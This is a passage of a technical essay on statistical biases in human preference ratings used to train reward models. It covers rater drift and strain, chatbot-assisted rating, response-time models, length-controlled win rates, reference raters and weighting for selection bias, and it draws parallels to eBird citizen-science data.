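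*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied a rhetorical contrast common in research papers and checked whether annotators' labels shifted in one direction. Two annotators marked which examples they found annoying, and each saw 80 items again without warning. One repeated the earlier label on 61 of them and the other on 67, and the changes showed no clear tendency to go one way. Yet the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on text from 2026 rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, which the annotator labeled on a different day. Because the items were in random order, this shift mostly affected the overall rate and not the comparisons between groups of papers.

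Flexible models of change need more data than fixed scores do. Suppose a developer uses questions with known answers to check whether a rater's accuracy has dropped from 80% to 70%. With 50 questions in each period, the difference has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 in each, the standard error is about 4 points. Partial pooling can help when many raters change in similar ways, for example by tiring near the end of a session.

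### Working conditions that affect many raters at once

A change that affects all raters in the same direction is harder to find, because they may still agree with one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider how stress might cause such a change. They use "rater state" to mean a rater's emotions and attention while rating, and the ability to regulate them. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

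Their model lets the Bradley-Terry scores depend on the rater's state, s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = sigmoid(r_A(s) − r_B(s))

The reward model, however, is trained on ratings from both strained and unstrained raters. If a fraction f of ratings comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing A by δ, the overall chance of choosing A rises by fδ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the rise is 0.03. A pair that would have split evenly now splits 53 to 47 in favor of A, and the fitted gap between the scores rises from zero to 0.12.

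Training can amplify this small gap. If training reached its ideal solution, the odds of producing A instead of B would change by a factor of exp(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If β is 0.1, the factor is 3.3. In practice, the effect would depend on how training proceeds and on which features of the response the reward model learned to score highly.

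Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Shared conditions would also reduce the independent information in the ratings. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the ratings would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation in RLHF.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labelers, who have had to view violent and abusive material. There is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses, and none that strain has changed their choices. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that a rater will favor validating responses more strongly the more distressing content they have seen. Only companies with records for individual raters can test this prediction.

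A company with timestamps and rater identifiers could start by checking whether raters' choices change over a session or with the share of distressing prompts they have recently seen. It would also have to account for changes in the prompts, guidelines and model, any of which could produce the same trend. Randomly assigning some raters to take breaks or to work on neutral prompts first would give stronger evidence, particularly if all raters then judged the same pairs.

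### New tools: Merlin and chatbots

A person's results can also change suddenly when they start using a new tool. With Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds by sound, a beginner can list birds they wouldn't have recognized a week earlier. Coleman (2026) reported in July, in *My favorite bird identification app will soon feed a huge biodiversity database*, that a planned update will send Merlin's identifications to eBird automatically.

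Goodman's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* compares people with the app over 144 paired counts. People made 382 detections and Merlin made 222. People's identifications were correct 92% of the time, and Merlin's 86%. The app found only four species that the observers missed, so it would probably add more to a beginner's list than to an expert's. Two devices running Merlin at the same time produced different lists in 57% of counts.

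A sudden rise in an observer's score may therefore mean that the person installed an app such as Merlin. The rise is real in that the observer now lists more of the birds present. But people who rely on Merlin may also share its mistakes, so their errors may no longer be independent. A checklist field for how the observer identified each bird would help separate the person's skill from the app's.

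Chatbots are a similar tool for raters. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true figure may be higher, because use is hard to detect and more experienced researchers reported it more often. The paper also cites a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which 34% of participants on the crowdwork platform Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions.

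These figures are for written answers. Workers may have less reason to use a chatbot when they only have to click on the better response, but chatbot use would be harder to detect. Most of the researchers who had noticed the problem relied on writing style, which is absent when raters only click, or on unusually fast answers. A fast choice could also come from a careless rater or an easy pair.

A rater who asks a chatbot to find a source for a doubtful claim may catch more errors than before. But if many raters copy a chatbot's choice, a Dawid-Skene model could overestimate their accuracy because they agree, as with the copying raters described earlier. If the chatbot is related to the model in training, the reward model would also learn that chatbot's preferences from ratings labeled as human.

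A developer could check whether raters are copying chatbots by asking several popular chatbots to judge the same pairs. A rater who starts to agree with one of them much more often, particularly on pairs where the chatbot disagrees with most people, may have begun to copy it. Agreement that was always high is harder to interpret, because the rater may have similar tastes.

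## Correcting for effort

A checklist reflects effort as well as skill. Longer searches find more birds, so a map of volunteers' raw reports partly shows where people spent the most time. To correct for this, ecologists exclude extreme checklists, include duration and distance in the model, and predict the results of one standard checklist at every site. Developers could treat ratings of AI responses the same way if time spent rating reflects effort as time spent searching does, but when a rater chooses between two responses, a long time may just mean that the two were close in quality.

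### Filters, covariates and a standard checklist

eBird's guide for analysts recommends keeping only stationary and traveling checklists of up to 6 hours and 10 kilometers, at speeds below 100 kilometers an hour, with 10 or fewer observers. Before filtering, some checklists in its example data had as many as 180 observers.

Other analysts set stricter limits. *Scaling multi-species occupancy models to large citizen science datasets* excluded trips longer than 3 kilometers, about a third of the traveling checklists, because each checklist gives only one location. Feng and Che-Castaldo (2021), in *Comparing the reliability of relative bird abundance indices from standardized surveys*, allowed up to 5 hours and 5 kilometers. They also removed checklists with fewer than five species, because these often come from people looking for one particular bird. But a short list can also come from a place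 with few birds, so this filter could make poor sites look richer than they are. Similarly, a developer who discarded ratings with no flagged errors, assuming the rater hadn't looked, would make the responses seem worse than they are.

A ten-minute checklist and a five-hour checklist both pass these filters, so analysts also include duration, distance, start time and number of observers as covariates. In eBird's *Encounter Rate*, duration, distance and start time were among the five most important predictors of whether a Georgia checklist included a Wood Thrush.

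The analyst can then standardize predictions by holding the effort covariates fixed and varying only the location. In the Georgia example, the standard checklist has one observer, who starts at 6:40 a.m. on June 15 and travels 2 kilometers in an hour. The result is an encounter rate, the chance that this checklist would include the bird. The encounter rate is lower than occupancy because the standard observer sometimes misses the bird, and it is proportional to occupancy only if the remaining chance of a miss is similar everywhere.

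In *Analytical guidelines to increase the value of community science data*, Johnston, Hochachka and colleagues (2021) tested these steps by adding them one at a time. They trained models on 2018 checklists from the southeastern coastal plain of the United States, then predicted reports on 2017 checklists and in a standardized survey. For the Wood Thrush, complete checklists helped most, and filtering by effort made little difference. For the chuck-will's-widow, a camouflaged bird that calls at night, the effort covariates helped most, probably because they include the time of day. All the steps together gave the best model for both species. With small samples of thrush data, the benefit shrank, but the full method still did no worse than using the unrefined data.

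These results suggest that recording the conditions of each search is more useful than discarding the most extreme searches. A developer who only removes ratings made in under five seconds is taking the less useful step.

### How much a blank is worth

The value of search time is easiest to see when a rater checks one response for errors. Suppose the response contains an error and the rater has a constant chance λ (lambda) per minute of noticing it. Divide t minutes into n short intervals. The chance of noticing nothing in one interval is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance of noticing nothing in all of them is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt), which gives:

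P(error found within t minutes) = 1 − exp(−λt)

If ψ is the chance that a response contains an error and raters never flag sound responses, the chance of an error after t minutes without a flag is:

P(error | no flag after t minutes) = ψ exp(−λt) / [ψ exp(−λt) + 1 − ψ]

With ψ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the chance of an error is 20.6% after one minute without a flag, but only 3.4% after five minutes. An occupancy model with a single detection probability would treat these two blanks as equal evidence. Under the exponential curve, each minute of searching without finding an error lowers the log odds of an error by λ, so a blank should count in proportion to the search time. If raters have the same λ and miss errors independently, three blanks from raters who each search for one minute provide as much evidence as one blank from a rater who searches for three minutes, and the chance of an error falls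 to 8.7% either way.

The rate λ must also depend on the length of the response, since a minute is enough to check a short paragraph but not a long essay. A simple approach is to measure time in minutes per hundred words.

More time doesn't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to recognize an error. To allow for this, the analyst can multiply the detection curve by a ceiling, a, the share of errors that the rater could ever recognize:

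P(error found within t minutes) = a[1 − exp(−λt)]

If a is 0.6, the chance of an error after five minutes without a flag is 16%, compared with 3.4% under the simple curve. Even with unlimited time, it would be 15%.

The formula also needs to match the raters' instructions. Suppose raters stop as soon as they find an error and otherwise give up after five minutes. With λ = 0.5, they would spend 1.6 minutes on average on responses they flag and five minutes on those they don't. An analyst who regressed flags on time would then wrongly conclude that searching longer makes people less likely to find errors. For a flagged response, the analyst should instead use the probability density of finding an error at exactly time t, which is λ exp(−λt). Asking raters to read to the end even after they find an error would also avoid the problem.

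### Why close choices take longer

When raters choose between two responses, there is no blank to interpret, and the time they take may not reflect effort. A rater may choose quickly because one response is obviously better, or slowly because the two are almost equally good.

Psychologists often describe such choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it favors one strongly enough. The running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, the difference in value between the options, with random fluctuations. The person chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary, b, and B if it reaches −b. A more cautious person has a higher b and waits for more evidence.

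Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas for choices and times:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(2bv)

mean decision time = b tanh(bv) / v, or b² when v = 0

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that rises from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the score gap multiplied by 2b, so the drift-diffusion model adds a prediction about time without changing the usual prediction about choices. With b = 1, the formulas give these values, with time in the model's own units:

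| Difference in value, v | Chance of choosing the better response | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better response) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Decision time is most informative when nearly everyone agrees. As v rises from 2 to 4, the choices barely change, but the mean time falls by almost half. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear reward models, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error from their method grows much more slowly.

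More caution makes choices slower and more accurate. If v stays at 1 and b rises from 1 to 2, the chance of choosing the better response rises from 88% to 98.2%, and the mean time rises from 0.76 to 1.93. A slow choice can therefore come from a close pair, where mistakes are common, or from a cautious rater, who makes few. For one person and one pair, with v and b fixed, the model makes choice and time independent, so that person's slow choices are as accurate as their fast ones.

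### Experiments with response times

Response times could help when raters disagree and some care more than others. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 0.5 and 30% prefer B by 2, all with b = 1. Raters choose A 52% of the time, but the average difference in value favors B by 0.25. Choices alone don't show that B has the higher average value if each rater is anonymous and rates only once. But the raters who prefer B decide about twice as fast, and the drift-diffusion model can use response times to estimate how strongly raters feel.

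Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference of such a group. They tested their method on 13,793 decisions in which 98 people chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences fitted separately to each person. They then hid who had made each choice and tried to recover that average from samples of up to 5,000 decisions.

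They measured success by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two sets of preference weights point in the same direction. The Bradley-Terry estimate leveled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, and the estimate that used response times reached about 0.998. As an angle, the error fell from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. This is an improvement on human data, but the standard method was already close, and choosing between sums of money involves far less reading than comparing two chatbot answers.

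The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, b. A careless rater who picks the longer response at a glance would therefore look like someone with a strong preference for length. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that response times let a reward model adapt to new types of rater when choices alone cannot, but its model also gives all raters the same boundary.

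Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images made from text prompts. They used an existing scoring model as the true reward and simulated both choices and response times from the drift-diffusion formulas. Their method estimated the rewards more accurately than training on choices alone did. This shows that the method works when the formulas are correct, but it doesn't show that people's response times follow them.

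When raters compare texts, much of the recorded time is reading time, which the drift-diffusion model treats as a delay separate from the decision. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, annotators averaged about 180 seconds per comparison, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds. If they spent most of that time reading, a difference of a few seconds in decision time would be hard to detect.

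*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's choices from fastest to slowest instead of using the exact formulas. It then trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster choices. In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, it matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% as much data.

Ranking by response time did not work as well with real times. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models, with four ratings for each pair. It performed poorly, even though they compared times only within each rater and among texts of similar length. When they instead ranked pairs by how strongly the four raters agreed, the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, was 3.0 percentage points higher than with the Bradley-Terry model. The ranking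 method can therefore use a good signal of preference strength, but these response times did not provide one. They may have been a poor signal because MultiPref's raters also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which added to the recorded time.

### When the timer misleads

Even for error checking, where more time should mean more detections, the exponential formula can fail because people decide how long to look. Birders may stay longer at a site with many birds, and raters may linger over a response that seems suspicious. Suppose raters spend three minutes on 60% of flawed responses but on only 20% of sound ones, and one minute on the rest. With ψ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5 as before, the results are:

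| Time without a flag | Chance of an error by the simple formula | True chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 minutes | 8.7% | 22.3% |

The longer search now leaves a higher chance of an error, because the rater's decision to keep looking was a sign of one. Adding the response's length and topic to the model would help only if they explained why the rater was suspicious. A better solution is to assign reading times at random, so that they no longer depend on the response.

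The recorded time may also include time when nobody was reading. If a rater reads for one minute and leaves the page open for another nineteen, the formula gives a 0.002% chance of an error instead of 20.6%. Capping the time at three minutes would raise the estimate to 8.7%, which is still too low. Records of scrolling and mouse movements could help exclude idle periods, but a careful reader may also keep still.

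eBird reduces this problem by separating birding trips from incidental sightings. eBird's *What is a protocol, and which do I choose?* also reserves the stationary and traveling categories for trips with a known start time and duration. A rating interface could similarly let people mark a rating as interrupted, without penalty.

Raters can also game a timer when penalties or rewards depend on it. If a company rejects ratings made in under a minute, a careless rater can click at once and wait before submitting. The filter then keeps that careless rating while removing honest ones made quickly. Planted errors are harder to game because raters have to read to find them, so a developer can use them to check whether longer times still go with better detection.

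### Comparisons within raters and within items

Some of these problems come from comparing different people or different texts. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, a method that used raw times and ignored differences in raters' speed did worse than a Bradley-Terry model that ignored time. Comparing each rater only with themselves removes stable differences in reading speed but not differences between items, so a rater's slowest ratings may simply be those of the longest texts.

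Comparing several people's times on the same item removes the effects of the item's length and general difficulty. The remaining differences reflect both effort and skill, since an expert may need only seconds to spot a mistake that a diligent beginner never finds.

With enough overlap, an analyst can adjust for both raters and items:

log(time) = average + rater effect + item effect + remainder

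Suppose the typical time is 60 seconds, a rater usually takes twice as long as others, and an item usually takes 1.5 times as long as others. The expected time for that rater on that item is 60 × 2 × 1.5 = 180 seconds. If the rater finishes in 60 seconds, they took a third of their expected time, even though 60 seconds is typical for the dataset.

The remainder is a better sign of unusual effort than the raw time, but a long remainder could still mean extra care, an interruption, or a choice that was close for this rater even if other people found it easy. If each item has only one rating, the analyst can't estimate the item effect directly and has to predict it from features such as length.

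A developer could isolate the effect of time by randomly giving each rater a short time limit on some tasks and a long one on others. The tasks would include planted errors and pairs with known answers, so comparing accuracy under the two limits would measure how extra time changes accuracy for those raters on those tasks.

### Length-controlled win rates

AI evaluation already uses a form of standardized prediction to deal with long answers. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a baseline model. The judge tends to favor longer answers, so a chatbot can raise its win rate by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this with a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

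log odds of a win = model effect + length effect × length difference + instruction effect

The length-controlled win rate is the win rate that the fitted regression predicts when the length difference is set to zero. For example, if the model effect is 0.2 and longer answers add 0.6, the chatbot wins 69% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 55%. This is the same operation as predicting what a one-hour bird checklist would record at every site.

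Dubois and colleagues tested how much verbosity could shift the results. When they asked the baseline model for concise or detailed answers, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98.

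The correction can remove too much, because an answer is sometimes longer for good reasons, such as an extra example or a necessary warning. Setting the length difference to zero estimates how the answers would compare if they were equally long, which may not be what a user cares about.

### Choosing a reference rater

A reward model could apply the same idea to the people who supply the ratings. The following design is a proposal. During training, the model would receive the rater's skill, u, and effort, e, along with each response:

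P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A, u, e) − r(B, u, e))

After training, the developer would fix u and e at one reference rater's values and use the resulting scores as the reward. This design is meant to capture how a hurried rater's choices differ from a careful one's, whereas giving hurried ratings less weight only reduces their influence.

Suppose A is a short, accurate answer and B is a long answer with a hidden mistake. Hurried raters choose A 40% of the time, and careful raters choose it 73% of the time. If 70% of the ratings come from hurried raters, A wins half the votes and an ordinary reward model gives the two answers equal scores. If the scores are instead set to match a careful reference rater, A scores 1.0 higher than B, while a hurried reference rater would put B ahead by 0.4.

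The developer can't correct for effort just by entering the recorded time as e and then predicting a slow rater's scores. In the drift-diffusion model, slow choices come mostly from close pairs, so the reward model might learn to associate slowness with small gaps and shrink the predicted gap for every pair. Randomly assigned time limits would avoid this because they don't depend on how close the pair is.

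The training data must also include enough ratings from people like the reference rater. When eBird's analysts looked for the best hour to find a Wood Thrush, they ignored the extremes of the day, where few checklists exist and the model's predictions are unreliable. A reward model would be similarly unreliable at predicting the choices of a specialist who reads for ten minutes if the data included almost no such raters.

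Ecologists choose their reference observers partly for convenience. Johnston and colleagues predicted what an average eBird participant would report at the best time of day, and Feng and Che-Castaldo set the observer effect to zero, which also represents a typical observer. A more skilled reference observer would report more birds everywhere, but the ranking of sites would usually stay much the same.

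With AI responses, the choice of reference can determine which response scores highest, so it is a value judgment. For medical advice, a developer might choose a doctor who checks every claim, because a dangerous mistake can harm a patient who doesn't notice it. But doctors may prefer technical language that patients can't follow. For a joke or a birthday message, the developer may want to predict an ordinary reader's hurried reaction. Rating data can't settle which reference is right, so developers should state their choice and report how the scores change under others.

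### Which datasets record time

Public data for testing these ideas are scarce. Echenique and colleagues state that standard preference datasets do not yet log response times. MultiPref is an exception. Kaufmann and colleagues used its time for each rating, although that time also covers the follow-up questions. HREF's researchers measured annotation time, but the average they published can't be used to adjust individual ratings. Sawarni and colleagues had to simulate response times for Pick-a-Pic.

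A more useful dataset would record separately when the rater opened the page, made the choice and finished any other questions. It would also include an ID for the rater, the order of their ratings, any time limit and an estimate of idle time. Most of these fields would be easy to collect, but developers would need to add them before rating begins, because nobody can reconstruct them afterward.

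## Correcting for which items are rated and by whom

Predicting the choices of one reference rater accounts for differences in skill and effort, but not for which items were rated. If most ratings concern coding, the reward model learns mostly about coding, however careful the raters were. Dawid-Skene models do not correct for this because they take the items and raters as given.

Ecologists face this problem because volunteers choose their own sites and species. Johnston and colleagues' 2022 review describes two resulting biases. Spatial bias means that volunteers go far more often to places that are easy to reach, such as those near home or a road, or where the wildlife is rich or rare. Reporting preference means that they record the species that interest them. Complete checklists reduce this preference but don't remove it, since a person may start a checklist only because an interesting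 bird has appeared.

### Chosen prompts and skipped votes

People who compare chatbots on a public website choose their prompts much as birders choose where to walk. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government site where users write a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote. Science, technology and education account for 32% of prompt topics, and health for 3.2%, possibly because schools use the site heavily. The mix may shift, since Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a digital skills program.

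The mix of prompts affects the overall ranking if different kinds of prompt lead to different rankings. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 89,000 votes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. When they ranked models separately for each language family, the top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Some of this movement is probably chance, because some languages have few votes. But grouping votes by language separated the models much more clearly than grouping them at random, so the overall ranking depends on how many votes come from each language.

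Users also choose when to vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses a release of the French data with 641,277 conversation turns and about 208,000 reactions, roughly one for every three turns. Users can continue a conversation before they vote, so not every turn without a reaction is a skipped vote. Still, people may vote more often when one response is clearly better or annoys them.

*Improving the reliability of citizen science data* (Mugford, 2021) found a related pattern on iNaturalist NZ, where people in New Zealand share sightings of wildlife. The more sightings a person had already shared on a walk, the less likely they were to share the next one. The lack of a sighting late in a walk is therefore weaker evidence that a species was absent than the lack of one early on. Users could likewise vote less often as a long chatbot session goes on.

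Researchers sometimes add another selection effect by discarding some of the ratings. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's HH dataset, which leaves out comparisons where the rater expressed only the weakest preference. Suppose 40% of raters clearly prefer A, 10% clearly prefer B, and 25% slightly prefer each. A wins 65% of all choices, which gives a fitted Bradley-Terry gap of 0.62. Dropping the slight preferences raises A's share to 80% and the gap to 1.39.

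### When a few people supply most of the ratings

Mugford notes that a small number of participants typically gather most of a citizen science project's data. Some preference datasets are similar. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give the number of conversations and users for three of them:

| Dataset | Conversations | Users | Conversations per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 338,704 | 143 | 2,369 |
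| OpenAssistant | 66,497 | 13,500 | 4.9 |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 | 2.7 |

Averages can hide further inequality. When Anthropic's researchers looked for their most prolific crowdworkers, they found that roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. If s_j is rater j's share of the ratings, a simple measure of concentration is:

effective number of raters = 1 / Σ_j s_j²

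If 20 of the 143 people supplied 80% of the final dataset, the effective number of contributors is at most 31, meaning the dataset is at least as concentrated as one to which 31 people contributed equally.

Participation was more even in the Community Alignment dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports 3,603 annotators who completed a median of 26 conversations each and a maximum of 249, so the busiest annotator supplied at most about half a percent of the conversations. Nobody can calculate this share for the French site, which has no user accounts, or for the public Arena data, which omit voters' identities.

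How much weight a prolific rater should get depends on how similar that rater's judgments are to one another. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer response, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1 because of personal taste. By the earlier formula for correlated ratings, a person with 1,000 ratings provides as much information as 9.9 independent ratings, and a person with 10 provides as much as 5.3. The first person should therefore get about twice the weight of the second, but would get 100 times the weight in ordinary reward model training.

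Adjusting for participation does not always matter. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated one set of category averages twice, once weighting each pair of responses equally and once weighting each annotator equally. The two sets of averages differed by less than one point in every category, but they covered only 44 cases.

### Subsampling and weighting

Suppose a developer has 1,000 ratings, 80% about coding and 20% about medicine, and wants a reward model that serves both subjects equally. Subsampling discards ratings at random from the larger group until the mix is right. Here it discards 600 coding ratings and keeps 200 ratings on each subject.

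Weighting keeps every rating but changes how much each one counts. Each rating's weight is its group's target share divided by that group's actual share. If 80% of the ratings are for coding and 20% are for medicine, and the target is 50% each, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for coding and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for medicine. If response A wins 60% of the coding comparisons and 40% of the medical ones, it wins 56% overall before weighting and 50% after. To train a reward model this way, the developer multiplies each rating's term in the training formula by its weight.

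Unequal weights make estimates less precise, because a few ratings then have a large influence. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted ratings that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The weights in the example add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640. The formula assumes that all ratings are equally noisy and independent. The loss grows quickly as one group gets rarer:

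| Medicine's share of 1,000 ratings | Weight for coding | Weight for medicine | Effective sample after weighting | Ratings left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.625 | 2.5 | 640 | 400 |
| 5% | 0.526 | 10 | 190 | 100 |
| 2% | 0.510 | 25 | 78 | 40 |

These are inverse-probability weights, since each one is proportional to the target share divided by the chance of being sampled. Chatbot Arena already uses such weights for pairs of models. Its software shows some pairs more often than others, and Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's term in the Bradley-Terry formula by the probability of showing that pair. The software sets these probabilities, so they are known exactly, but an analyst has to estimate from the data how likely a user is to ask about medicine. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the Bradley-Terry model assumes unbiased sampling, but the weights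 for model pairs don't change the mix of prompts and voters.

In ecology, both corrections have often changed little. According to Johnston and colleagues' review, spatial subsampling had a negligible effect on the conclusions of many studies, and it can leave too few records of rare species. *Estimating species distributions from spatially biased citizen science data* (Johnston, Moran and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on weighting. It fitted occupancy models for 138 bird species to volunteers' records from Great Britain and compared the results with an unbiased survey of the same area and period.

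In most of Britain, the volunteer data gave accurate estimates without weights, and adding weights did not change average accuracy. The exception was the Scottish Highlands, where volunteers had made few visits and the environment differs from that of the rest of Britain. The unweighted models overestimated occupancy there on average, and weights made the estimates more accurate but no more precise.

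A plausible explanation is that the models learned how birds relate to habitat mainly from the well-visited lowlands and applied the same relationships to the Highlands. A reward model could similarly apply what it learned from ratings of coding answers to medical answers. Its input includes the prompt, so with enough medical ratings it can learn what raters want from medical answers without weighting the ratings. Weighting should matter most for subjects that have few ratings and in which people want something different from what they want in heavily rated subjects. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on preference data.

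### Causes that nobody recorded

Weighting by topic works only if the recorded medical ratings resemble the missing ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain why the two may differ when users write their own prompts. Medical experts are more likely to ask specialized medical questions, and they may also prefer answers full of technical detail. Someone analyzing the data could then conclude that people in general want technical answers to such questions, when the preference comes from the experts who ask them.

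Suppose experts supply 80% of the 200 medical ratings and prefer the technical answer 80% of the time, while other people prefer it 30% of the time. The technical answer then gets 70% of the medical ratings. If the system is for the general public, and 5% of the public are experts, its share should be 32.5%. Giving every medical rating a weight of 2.5 leaves the share at 70%, because it multiplies the ratings for and against the technical answer equally.

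The developer could correct the average by giving experts' ratings a weight of 0.0625 and other people's a weight of 4.75, but only if the dataset recorded expertise. The 200 weighted ratings would have an effective sample size of only 44.

Statisticians call the necessary condition "missing at random". It means that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a rating exists is unrelated to what the rating would have been. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) assumes this in its method for ranking language models. The method estimates both the probability that a comparison has a label and the probability of each answer. It can use flexible machine learning for both and still produce valid confidence intervals, but it can't correct for causes of missing votes that are absent from the data.

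Skipped votes can easily break the condition. Suppose users are evenly split between A and B, but those who prefer A vote 60% of the time and those who prefer B vote 30%. A then receives 67% of the votes. If this happens on every topic, weighting by topic won't change A's share.

Ecologists have tried to deal with such cases by modeling site choice jointly with the outcome. A simple version has two linked equations:

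log odds that someone visits site i = a_0 + a_1 x_i + c z_i

log odds that the species is present at site i = b_0 + b_1 x_i + z_i

Here x_i is a recorded feature, such as distance to a road, and z_i is everything unrecorded that affects the species. If c is positive, volunteers tend to visit places that are better for the species than the recorded features suggest. A lack of visits is then weak evidence that the species is absent, and the model lowers its estimates for unvisited sites.

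The analyst never observes z_i, so the model must assume something about it, usually that nearby sites have similar values. For preference data, "nearby" could mean prompts with similar meanings, but the results would then depend on how the analyst measured similarity. Johnston and colleagues warn that joint models can also restrict the analyst to simpler models of the wildlife itself. A reward model with billions of parameters would be much harder to fit jointly with a model of who votes.

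An experiment would give firmer evidence. Johnston and colleagues suggest that giving volunteers incentives to visit different sites can serve as an experimental change in bias. A chatbot site could likewise ask randomly selected users to vote before they continue. If 90% of each group in the example voted when asked, A's share would fall from 67% to 50%, and the difference would measure the effect of skipping.

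### Gaps that no weight can fill

Weighting can't correct for a kind of item that nobody has rated. If no medical answers have been rated, the formula for medicine's weight divides by zero, and any weight the developer chose instead would have no ratings to multiply. Weighting therefore requires that every relevant kind of item have some chance of being rated, a condition called positivity. A reward model will still score medical answers without such ratings, but only by extrapolating from other subjects.

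Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested an extreme case with a version of the HH data. In the original, raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts that tried to elicit harmful behavior. The modified version adds artificial labels for each kind of prompt under the other standard. They trained three types of reward model, each given the standard as an input. When the training data paired each standard only with its original kind of prompt, all three models scored just below 55% on the opposite combinations, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of those combinations.

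The remedy for a gap in coverage is to collect new data. *Evaluation of the Spatial Biases and Sample Size* (Kays, Lasky and colleagues, 2021) describes a wildlife camera project in North Carolina that set goals for each habitat, encouraged volunteers to place cameras in neglected areas, and sent staff to fill the remaining gaps. To measure coverage, Kays and colleagues compared the 4,295 camera sites with 9,586 random points across the state, and counted a habitat as adequately sampled if it had more than 40 cameras. In the mountains, volunteers had put only 26 cameras in places with 98% to 100% tree cover, and staff added 18. Staff cameras brought 6.8% of the combinations of region and habitat up to that standard.

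A developer could follow the same steps, using a random sample of prompts from the system's intended users in place of the random points. The developer would sort these prompts by subject, language and difficulty, count the existing ratings in each category, and pay raters to judge more items where the count was low. Assigning prompts to raters at random would also stop experts from rating only their own questions. The threshold of 40 comes from studies of camera traps, so the developer would need a different one for ratings.

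### Matching raters to a population

Pollsters make a similar correction for who responds, called poststratification. They estimate opinion within each group, then average the groups, weighting each by its share of the population. Suppose response A wins 65% of votes from people aged 18 to 34, 55% from those aged 35 to 54, and 40% from those 55 and over. If these groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the raters, A wins 59.5% of the votes. If they make up 25%, 35% and 40% of the population, the poststratified estimate is 51.5%.

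Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, applied this method to preference data. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, and each person compared two of 28 language models in a conversation. A Bradley-Terry model with ties and partial pooling gave each language model an overall score, plus adjustments for raters' age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues then combined them using census data:

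population score = overall score + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment)

Each average weights the groups by their population shares, and the factor 1/√3 gives the three adjustments combined the same scale as a single adjustment.

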